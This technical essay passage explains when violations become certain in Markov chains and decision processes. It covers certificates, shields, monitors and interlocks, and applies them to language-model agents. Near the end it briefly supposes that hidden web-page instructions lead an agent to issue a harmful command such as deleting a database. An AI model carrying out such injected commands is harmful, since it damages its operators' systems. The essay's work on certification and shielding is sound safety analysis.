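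For the walk with p = 1/2, V can be the stock itself, which stays constant in expectation and falls by 1 with probability one half. This is enough because, for any limit H, only finitely many stocks lie between 1 and H. By the block argument, the walk therefore almost surely reaches 0 or exceeds H. Since V cannot rise in expectation, a walk that starts at k exceeds H before reaching 0 with probability at most k/H. With H = 1,000, a stock of one part runs out with probability at least 99.9%. Since H can be as large as we like, the walk reaches 0 with probability 1.

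McIver and Morgan also show why the rule can't be wrongly applied to a walk that rises with probability 2/3. The function V(k) = 2 − 1/2^(k−1) stays constant in expectation and falls whenever the stock does. But as the stock grows, V approaches 2 and its falls shrink towards zero. The rule requires a positive value for d(2) even though V never equals 2, and no positive value is possible.

### Infinite systems where the graph still decides

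Some infinite systems consist of infinitely many separate finite chains. Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer call a program weakly finite if it can reach only finitely many states from each initial state. An example is the same walk if it also stops at an upper limit N, where N is an input that can be any whole number. A weakly finite program terminates almost surely if and only if every reachable state has a path to a terminating state, as in the finite theorem.

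Esparza and colleagues prove this by discarding a set of runs with probability zero. If a fair or biased coin decides each move of the walk, it almost surely comes up "fall" twice in a row at some point, later three times, then four, and so on. Every run with this pattern stops, whatever N is, because a long enough series of falls empties the stock. They rewrite the program so that it produces only such runs, and then apply an ordinary, nonprobabilistic termination prover.

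Esparza and Krasotin (2025), in *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation*, study systems whose states are words of any length and whose transitions a finite automaton can describe. One example is a row of cells, some of which hold a token. At each step a token moves to a neighbouring cell and absorbs any token already there. A row with at least one token almost surely ends up with exactly one, whatever the probabilities of the possible moves, as long as none is zero. The number of cells never changes, so each row belongs to a finite chain. If the row can also grow and shrink at one end, the result no longer holds for all probabilities. Their simple example is the random walk, which they say almost surely reaches 0 if p < 0.5. This is also true at p = 0.5.

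Even when the graph determines the answer, there may be no algorithm that can find it, because there are infinitely many finite chains to check. Suppose that the system's states are words whose lengths never change, and that a given automaton describes which words can reach which. Esparza and Krasotin prove that an algorithm can then decide in exponential space whether the system almost surely halts, but that no algorithm can decide whether it almost surely reaches a given set of words. Reducing the second problem to the first by halting the system at its first visit to the set can fail, because this changes which words can reach which, and an automaton may be unable to describe the result. If the words can change length, both problems are undecidable, even when all the possible transitions from a word are equally likely.

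Novozhilov and colleagues give an algorithm for programs with a single counter, where the probabilities do matter. The counter behaves periodically far from its starting value, so the algorithm can replace each infinite part of the chain with a few states. It labels these states by whether the counter might never return, is certain to return in finite expected time, or is certain to return but has an infinite expected return time. A graph search of the resulting finite chain then gives the answer.

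In one of their examples, a program has a single counter and stops when it becomes negative. When the counter is even, it rises by 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls by 1. When it is odd, it rises by 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise falls by 2. The average change is therefore a rise of 0.8 from an even value and a fall of 1.1 from an odd one. In the long run the counter is even 3/7 of the time, so it falls by about 0.29 per step on average, and the program stops in finite expected time. With two or more counters, the problem is undecidable in general.

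### Continuous states

Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so a model of a physical system often has uncountably many states. The probability of moving to any particular state is then usually zero, so a graph of transitions between individual states is useless. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, use absorbing sets instead. A set is absorbing if, from every state in it, the next state is almost surely in the set too.

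A counterpart of the finite theorem holds under two assumptions. The set of safe states must be compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded), and the distribution of the next state must vary continuously with the current state. Then a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 from every state if and only if the safe set contains no non-empty absorbing subset.

The proof resembles the deletion search for the safe invariant set. Let A₀ be the safe set, and let each later set Aₙ₊₁ contain the safe states from which the next state is almost surely in Aₙ. A system that starts in Aₙ almost surely stays safe for n steps. If none of these sets is empty, compactness ensures that they share at least one state, and the states they all share form the largest absorbing subset. If some Aₙ is empty, every safe state has a positive probability of a violation within n steps. By continuity and compactness,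 this probability has a positive lower bound over all safe states, so the block argument shows that a violation is certain.

Byl and Tedrake's walking robots, for example, have no absorbing set of upright states, because the slope at any step can be steep enough to cause a fall.

If an absorbing subset does exist, the probabilities can still matter. Tkachev and Abate analyse a system that multiplies its state x by a normally distributed random number at every step and is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the random number has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The state 0 is absorbing, because any multiple of 0 is 0. From every other state, the next state can be anywhere on the line, whatever σ is. But the logarithm of |x| is a random walk, and its average change is negative only if σ is below about 1.89. If it is negative, the system may stay safe for ever while x shrinks towards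 0. If σ is larger, the system almost surely becomes unsafe unless it starts at exactly 0. For σ = 0.9 and a start at x = 0.1, the chance of staying safe for ever is at least 99%.

In a finite chain, a run that never violates ends up in a safe bottom component. In Tkachev and Abate's example, a surviving run approaches the absorbing state 0 but never reaches it. They rule this out with a stronger assumption, that the probability of landing in any given set varies continuously with the current state. Every surviving run then almost surely reaches the largest absorbing subset. The example does not satisfy this assumption, because the probability of landing exactly on 0 is 1 from 0 and zero from every other state.

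Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, extend the analysis to agents that choose actions. They call a set weakly absorbing if, as in a safe invariant set, every state in it has an action that almost surely keeps the agent in the set. If the safe states and the available actions each form a compact set, and the next state's distribution varies continuously with the state and action, then the agent has some chance of staying safe for ever from some state exactly when the safe set contains a weakly absorbing subset.

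They also give an example without compactness. An agent picks any whole number, which then falls by one at each step until it reaches 1, the bad state. The agent can pick a number large enough to avoid a violation for any planned lifetime, but every number eventually falls to 1, so a violation is certain under every policy. In a finite decision process, by contrast, an agent that can avoid all risk over every finite horizon can also avoid it for ever.

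The 2021 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* lists computing absorbing sets, even approximately to a chosen precision, as an open problem. Tkachev and Abate note that a negligible change to a model can eliminate every absorbing subset of a compact safe set, so when the model comes only from measurements, the data are not enough to establish that such a subset exists.

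### Risks that shrink over time

A chain can also avoid a violation forever if its risk shrinks quickly enough. Let p_t be the probability of a violation at step t, given that none has happened yet, with each p_t below 1. The probability that no violation ever occurs is the product of all the factors 1 − p_t, which is positive if and only if the sum of the p_t is finite.

To prove this, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), the probability of surviving n steps is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first n risks, and this bound goes to zero as n grows. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step N add up to less than one half, so a run that survives the first N steps has a probability of less than one half of a later violation. The probability of surviving the first N steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the probability of never having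 a violation is positive.

A violation can be certain even if the risk at each step approaches zero. If p_t is 1/(t + 1), the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), so a violation is certain. These risks add up to infinity, as do the falling risks in the Weibull curves for AI agents, which is why those curves also approach zero. If p_t is 1/(t + 1)², however, the probability of surviving for ever is exactly one half.

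Suppose engineers keep improving variant A, in which each job initially ends in a violation with probability 0.001. If they halve this risk after every 1,000 jobs, the risks add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the agent survives forever with probability about e^(−2), or 14%. If each halving instead takes twice as many jobs as the one before, every stage adds a total risk of 1. The agent survives each stage with a probability of about 37%, so a violation is certain even though the risk per job goes to zero.

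### A policy that takes fewer and fewer risks

An agent can make its risk shrink from job to job if its policy uses unbounded memory. Suppose the agent in variant C never parks, and on its nth visit to Working it works fast with probability 1/2^n and otherwise carefully. Only fast work can lead to Bad, so the nth job has a risk of 0.001/2^n. These risks add up to 0.001, so the agent never reaches Bad with probability about 0.999.

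If the agent instead works fast on the nth job with probability 1/n, that job has a risk of 0.001/n. These risks add up to infinity, so a violation is certain. But after a million jobs, about 98.6% of runs have still had no violation, and it takes more than 10^300 jobs for half of the runs to have had one.

From the second job onwards, the same transitions are possible under both policies, and the agent can still reach Bad after any history without a violation. The graph of the induced chain therefore can't distinguish the policy that may survive from the one that cannot. The proof for finite chains fails here because this chain has no smallest non-zero transition probability.

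The fundamental theorem of end components still applies, so under both policies the agent almost surely works fast only finitely often. With probabilities of 1/2^n, nearly all runs safely reach a point after which the agent never works fast again. With probabilities of 1/n, an agent that survived for ever would almost surely work fast infinitely often, so the probability of surviving for ever is zero.

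There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether a violation is certain under a single policy with unlimited memory. The agent in variant C could work carefully while it runs a computer program in its memory, one instruction per job, and switch permanently to fast work if the program halts. A violation is then certain if the program halts and impossible if it doesn't, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

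The answers to questions about all policies still depend only on the graph of the decision process, even though these include policies with unlimited memory. In variant A, for example, the agent cannot reduce its risk in this way, because every job carries a risk of one in a thousand however the agent does it.

### Hidden states

An agent often cannot see which state it is in. In a partially observable decision process, it receives an observation after each step, and several states may produce the same observation. States with the same observation offer the same actions. A known policy with bounded memory still induces a finite chain, so the analysis of that policy does not change. Hidden states do affect what any policy could achieve, because a policy can use only past actions and observations.

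To decide whether the agent can avoid every risk, we can track the set of states it might be in. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have led to and that matches the observation. This set depends only on which transitions are possible. We then run the same deletion search on these sets instead of on states, starting by deleting every set that contains a bad state. If the initial set remains, the agent can stay safe forever.

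Suppose the agent in variant C cannot park and cannot tell whether a careful job has left a fault, so Idle and Degraded look the same. It can start a job or repair the machine in either state, but starting a job with a faulty machine or repairing a healthy one leads to Bad. An agent that could tell the two states apart would never violate. Without that information, both actions may lead to Bad after a careful job, so the search deletes the set {Idle, Degraded}. It then deletes {Working}, because careful work may lead to the deleted set and fast work may lead to Bad. Deleting {Working} in turn causes the search to delete {Idle} and {Degraded}.

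A violation is now certain under every policy. In general, this happens exactly when the agent cannot reach any state from which it could stay safe for ever if it knew it was there. If it can reach such a state, it can guess when it has arrived and act accordingly, and the guess is right with non-zero probability. If it cannot, then from any state it may be in, every policy leads to a violation within 2^n steps with probability at least q^(2^n), where n is the number of states and q is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The block argument then shows that a violation is certain.

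Hiding the fault also changes how the agent should work. Its next action carries a risk of at least 10% after a careful job, whereas a fast job without a violation shows that the machine is healthy. The agent should therefore always work fast, which gives it 1,000 jobs on average.

The drawback of tracking sets is that a process with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, which is 31 for five states and about 10^15 for 50. The problem is complete for exponential time, so any algorithm's running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

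Calculating the exact risk is harder still, because the agent needs to know how likely it is to be in each state as well as which states are possible. There are infinitely many such probability distributions, so the process again has an infinite state space. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy keeps the probability of a violation below one half, although an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time when the agent fully observes the state.

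The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word letter by letter and change state at random. By a classical result, no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability above one half. In the proof, an agent that observes nothing chooses the letters and decides when to stop. Stopping leads to permanent safety if the automaton is in an accepting state and to Bad otherwise. Each letter also carries a small, fixed chance of ending the run with a fair coin toss between safety and Bad, so that the agent cannot delay the outcome for ever. An agent that never stops therefore violates with probability one half. An agent can do better only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above one half, so deciding whether one can do better would solve the undecidable problem.

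An agent trying to cause a violation may also get arbitrarily close to certainty without reaching it. Suppose a hidden fuse burns through with probability one half at each step. Pressing a button causes a violation if the fuse has burned through and otherwise shuts the system down for good. An agent that waits n steps before pressing the button causes a violation with probability 1 − 1/2^n, but no policy achieves probability 1. Tracking sets of states can establish whether some policy achieves probability 1, but no algorithm can decide in general whether policies get arbitrarily close to 1.

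## What a certificate for an indefinitely running agent must establish

An agent with no planned end date needs a guarantee without a time limit. Testing alone cannot provide one, because even a finite model has infinitely many possible runs. Akshay and colleagues point out that success on sampled runs does not rule out a run that goes wrong. A certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm a result without repeating the work that produced it, can provide this guarantee for the model.

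### A closed set of safe states

To show that an agent never commits a violation, a certificate needs

1. a set of states that includes the starting state and no bad state,
2. at least one permitted action for each state in the set, and
3. evidence that no permitted action can lead out of the set.

For variant C, the set can be the four non-bad states, with every action permitted except "fast". The agent starts in the set and each permitted action keeps it there, so it never leaves. This holds on every run and under every policy that uses only permitted actions, including one that changes as the agent learns.

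A checker goes through the states once and looks up whether each possible outcome of each permitted action is in the set. Variant C has seven such outcomes. The checker doesn't search the graph or use probabilities, and its running time is linear in the size of the model. If the designer permits "fast" by mistake, the check fails at the transition from Working to Bad, so she learns what to fix.

The safe invariant set is the largest set that can pass this check, but smaller ones can pass too. A successful check is a proof even if the designer found the set with unreliable software or by guessing.

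In the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, the states labelled infinity form such a closed set. Their formally verified checker for numerical certificates takes a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds on models with up to about a million. It spends much of that time reading the files.

The checker can only confirm that the permitted actions stay in the set according to the model. Someone still has to show that the model lists every outcome that can really occur. In variant C, for example, an engineer has to show from the machine's design that a repair never leads to Bad.

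A closed set doesn't guarantee that the agent does anything useful. For example, the set containing only the state Parked, with the action "stay", passes the check. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) provides certificates for combined requirements, such as avoiding some states while reaching others with a given probability.

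### Certificates for a bound on the risk

Often the only closed set is useless, and a designer would rather prove that the risk is at most, say, 1%. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) gives certificates for such bounds. They are named after Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma provides a second system whose solutions prove that the first has none.

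To prove that the risk is at most λ under every policy, the certificate gives each state a non-negative number z(s), which is 1 for bad states. The numbers must satisfy

z(s) ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(t) × z(t) for every non-bad state s and every action a available there,

where the sum runs over all states t, and z must be at most λ in the starting state. The expected value of z then never rises, whatever the agent does. Since z is 1 in a bad state, the probability of ending up in one cannot exceed the value of z at the start.

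In variant B, an agent that works carefully and, in Degraded, parks or repairs with probability one half each has a true risk of 0.99%. A certificate for a bound of 1% can assign 0.01 to Idle, Working and Degraded, and 0 to Parked. In Degraded, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.00995, which is below 0.01, as required.

This check also takes only one pass, but it depends on the exact probabilities. If repairs went wrong with probability 0.0102 instead of 0.01, the right-hand side would be slightly above 0.01 and the certificate would be invalid. A designer can tolerate more error in the probabilities by claiming a weaker bound. With a bound of 2%, the corresponding certificate remains valid for failure probabilities up to about 0.0204.

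A closed-set certificate is the special case in which z is 0 inside the set and 1 outside. The inequality then requires every possible outcome of a permitted action to lie in the set, however unlikely. The certificate stays valid if the probabilities change, as long as no new transition appears.

Rounding errors can also make numerical certificates invalid. Chatterjee and colleagues found that a standard method using ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many certificates that failed an exact check. They obtained valid certificates for 396 of 447 test instances by using either exact arithmetic or careful rounding with smaller steps between estimates.

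End components can also make a false claim pass the check. Proving that the risk is at least λ under every policy requires the reversed inequality. In variant C without parking, assigning the value 1 to every state then passes the check, because it is one of the spurious solutions described earlier. Funke and colleagues avoid this by requiring the end components to be collapsed first, which requires either trusting more software or using a verified program for that step. Chatterjee and colleagues instead add their distance labels to the certificate. The labels must establish that a path to a bad state remains whatever the agent does, and in this example no valid labels exist.

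### Making a failure rarer and making it impossible

Suppose the designer of variant A adds a monitor that catches and corrects 99% of failed repairs, so that a repair leads to Bad with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The careful agent's average lifetime rises from 2,100 to 210,000 steps, but a violation is still certain because the transition from Degraded to Bad still exists. The monitor does not help an agent that works fast, which still lasts 2,000 steps on average.

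A second monitor that independently catches 99% of the remaining failures would raise the average to 21 million steps. But the failures that the first monitor misses may also be hard for the second to detect. If the second monitor catches only half of them, the average rises to just 420,000 steps.

Suppose an interlock, a device that makes an action impossible under certain conditions, keeps the machine switched off until a repair succeeds. A failed repair then leaves the agent in Degraded, where it can try again. Idle, Working and Degraded now form a closed set with the actions "start", "careful" and "repair". An agent that uses only these actions never violates, however often its repairs fail. The interlock does not affect "fast", so the designer still has to block it.

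This conclusion depends on the interlock never failing. If one repair in a billion still leads to Bad, a violation is certain again, though at one step a minute the agent lasts about 40,000 years on average. In the graph, an interlock that can fail is equivalent to a very good monitor, because the transition to Bad is still there. To model it as a true interlock, the designer must be able to justify leaving that transition out.

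Whether a violation is certain can also depend on what the monitor does after it catches a failure. Suppose the 99% monitor parks the agent permanently instead of correcting the repair. Of every 100 failed repairs, 99 lead to Parked and one leads to Bad, so the probability of an eventual violation falls from 100% to 1%. However, the agent starts only 1,000 jobs on average, compared with 100,000 if the monitor lets it continue. If an operator restarts the agent after every shutdown, a violation is certain again because Parked is no longer permanent.

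### Shields

A shield is a program that keeps a running agent inside a closed set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works even with an agent that has no information about the shield. But such an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

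The main example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second and, when a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

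To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the requirement with a simplified model of the tank. The result has 602 states, and they find those from which the controller can always avoid a violation. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to one of these states. The model includes the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so the same shield works for any probabilities.

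Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation in the model and blocks no more actions than necessary. The guarantee no longer holds if the tank behaves in a way the model excludes, such as leaking 3 litres a second. They count such a run as a success for the shield, because no shield can be designed to handle events that its model rules out.

In variant C, a shield blocks only "fast", so a learning agent can explore forever. In variant B, the shield also blocks "repair", so the agent must park at its first fault. In variant A, no shield can protect an agent that starts in Idle.

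### Shields that allow some risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could make a later violation unavoidable, even if the chance is tiny. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) observe that it may therefore block most actions, and that many systems cannot be made perfectly safe. They ask whether a shield can instead keep the total risk below a chosen limit without blocking any policy that stays within that limit.

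No shield can always keep the risk of a violation within a limit and also allow every policy that meets the limit. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 50%, and can either act safely or cause a violation there. The limit on the risk is 50%, so a policy that causes a violation in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is. A shield that allows both of these policies must allow the violation in each room. It therefore also allows a policy that causes a violation in both rooms, which violates with probability 100%.

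When an agent in the first room is about to cause a violation, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield allows the violation in both rooms, the risk may reach 100%. If it blocks the violation in either room, it interferes with a policy that respects the limit. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because a single risky action already breaks the limit, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere.

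Heck and colleagues therefore look for shields that respect the limit, even if they block some acceptable policies. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's attempted actions and permits each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still respects the limit. The shield may update only between runs, because updating during a run could let it permit the violation in the first room on one run and in the second room on another. An agent that runs indefinitely has only one run, so its shield would never become less strict.

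Simpler shields are based only on future risk from the current state. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next h steps below a limit. If the limit in variant A is 1% over 20 steps, an agent that always works fast faces ten risky jobs in that time, with a total risk just under 1%, so the shield allows it to continue. The calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated, so the shield never intervenes and a violation is certain to happen eventually.

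*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the worst-case risk when the probabilities are known only to within intervals, and it too does not count risks that the agent has already taken. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the action with the lowest risk and any others with a similar risk. Without a time limit, every action in Idle and Working in variant A has a risk of 1, so this rule would allow them all.

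A shield can also track a risk budget. *ProSh* (2025) gives each state a budget for future risk and updates it so that the expected budget after a step roughly matches the current one. However, this budget limits discounted risk. With a discount factor of 0.999, the fast agent in variant A has a discounted risk of about 33%, so it could stay within a 35% budget forever even though a violation is certain.

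### Language models as finite chains

A language model reads a text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a fixed language model with a finite context window is a finite Markov chain. Its states are all the texts that fit in the window, so with T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, there are roughly T^K states. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. They estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10^9632 possible transitions, so nobody could search the chain state by state.

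The model's final step, softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so the next K tokens can be any text of that length, whatever the window contains. All the full windows can therefore reach one another, and they form a single bottom component. A model that runs forever will almost surely produce every text that fits in its window infinitely often. If one of these texts is a harmful command that the system always carries out, the harm is certain.

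The same graph is consistent with very different waiting times before a violation. If a harmful command has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one in 10,000 after the tokens before it, the chance of the whole command is 10^−80 per attempt. At a hundred attempts a second, the average wait would be about 10^78 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But if hidden instructions on a web page cause the model to issue the command once in a thousand visits, the harm may come within days.

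Zekri and colleagues show how much the probabilities matter with a toy model that has two tokens, a window of three and 14 states. They vary the temperature. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable but leaves the graph unchanged. The chain settled into its long-run distribution in about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

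Whether a violation is certain also depends on how the program picks tokens. Many programs consider only the most likely tokens, which removes all the other edges. A program that always picks the most likely token makes the chain deterministic. Even without such a rule, limited numerical precision may remove some edges. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a positive value below about 10^−45, so the computer may round a tiny probability to zero. A program that picks tokens using a random number with 24 binary digits may never pick a token with a probability below about one in 17 million. A harmful text may still be possible without these edges, but the argument that every text is possible no longer applies.

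A real agent also does not generate text for ever. It may finish its task and stop, which adds an absorbing safe state, like Off in the earlier example. A violation is then no longer certain unless someone keeps giving the agent new tasks. Its owners may also replace the model after a year or two, long before an event with probability 10^−80 has any real chance of occurring.

An agent that can save files has far more states than its context window alone allows, and infinitely many if its storage can grow without limit. But the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the current window, and there are finitely many possible windows. If softmax gives every token a positive probability in every window, there is a smallest such probability q, and a command of L tokens always has a probability of at least q^L. By the block argument, an agent that never stops almost surely issues the command,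 whatever its files contain.

Whether the command then causes harm depends on the environment. If it has at least a one in a thousand chance of deleting a database each time, it is certain to delete it eventually. If administrators withdraw the agent's access after a week, the command does nothing from then on. If they keep fixing weaknesses, the risk may shrink fast enough for the agent to have some chance of never causing harm, as with the shrinking risks discussed earlier.

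### Certifying what a language-model agent may do

A language-model agent's actions are easier to certify than its text. The agent acts through tools, such as programs that send emails or edit files, and engineers can control which requests these tools accept. The states of the decision process describe the files, accounts and machines that the agent can affect. The certificate lists the requests that the tools accept in each state, and the checker treats the language model as a policy that may choose any of them.

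Suppose that a language model runs the maintenance agent and, in each state, picks every available action with at least some fixed positive probability. This assumption about the policy is cautious, but it is natural if every token has a positive probability, since the agent may then make any accepted request at any time.

| Available actions | Eventual violation from Idle |
|---|---|
| Variant A, all actions | certain |
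| Variant B, all actions | possible but not certain |
| Variant B without "fast" and "repair" | impossible |
| Variant C, all actions | possible but not certain |
| Variant C without "park" | certain |
| Variant C without "fast" | impossible |

In variant C, better training may make the model less likely to work fast, which helps in the same way as a monitor. Removing "fast" from the tools works like an interlock, and the result no longer depends on how the model was trained.

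The shield also needs access to the current state, because if faults are hidden, there may be no closed set of safe states. For an agent on the internet, much of the relevant state is on other people's computers.

A certificate can also be wrong because the model omits a transition. If engineers model a test environment as isolated when it still has a route to the internet, the closed set passes every check on the model, but the real agent can leave it. Someone has to examine the network to find the mistake, because a faster checker or a larger closed set would not reveal it.

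### Probability one or a bounded risk

Some researchers prefer guarantees that hold with probability one because any other threshold is hard to justify. Asadi and colleagues argue that even when a slightly lower probability might be enough, simplifications and errors in the model make it difficult to choose one. Their example is randomised distributed algorithms, which are commonly proved correct with probability one.

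A threshold on the risk per step has a further problem for an agent without a time limit. Any constant risk above zero makes an eventual violation certain, so a limit of one in a million per step has no clear meaning without a time period. Small risks also add up across agents, whereas zero risks still total zero. If a thousand independent agents each have a 0.1% risk of ever violating, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

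The case for certifying a bounded risk over a stated period is that observation cannot establish that a transition is absent. Akshay and colleagues show that samples cannot rule out an arbitrarily rare transition without a known p_min. Designers who insist on a probability-one guarantee may omit a transition from the model only because it has never occurred, or they may include every conceivable failure and be left with no useful closed set.

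But over long periods, a bounded risk also requires evidence about very rare events. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk, shows how to divide a total allowance. To keep three measures of risk within their limits for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, each measure may exceed its limit at each step with probability at most

δ/(3T).

The estimated probability has to be lower still, to leave room for estimation error. With δ = 1%, the allowance is about three in a million for 1,000 steps and three in a billion for a million steps. Supporting these figures by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 900,000 trials without a violation for the first and 900 million for the second. As T grows without limit, both the allowance and the permissible estimation error go to zero.

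*CENTRY* recommends equal shares only where there is no reason to favour one measure or step over another. A designer could instead halve the allowance at each step, which would keep the total below 1% forever, but the allowance would be down to about 10^−14 by the fortieth step.

It therefore seems better to use the two kinds of guarantee for different parts of the argument. A closed-set certificate can show that no violation occurs as long as its assumptions hold, such as that the interlock works and the tools reject forbidden requests. Engineers can then estimate how likely each assumption is to fail over a stated period. If an interlock has a one in 10,000 chance of failing within a year, and the other assumptions hold, the risk of a violation that year is at most one in 10,000.

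This bound doesn't depend on how many jobs the agent does, provided that heavier use doesn't wear out the interlock. By contrast, every additional repair adds risk with a monitor that misses a fixed share of failures. At the end of the year, engineers can inspect the interlock and renew the guarantee. If they renewed it every year and the yearly risk of failure stayed the same, the interlock would still fail eventually, after about 10,000 years on average.
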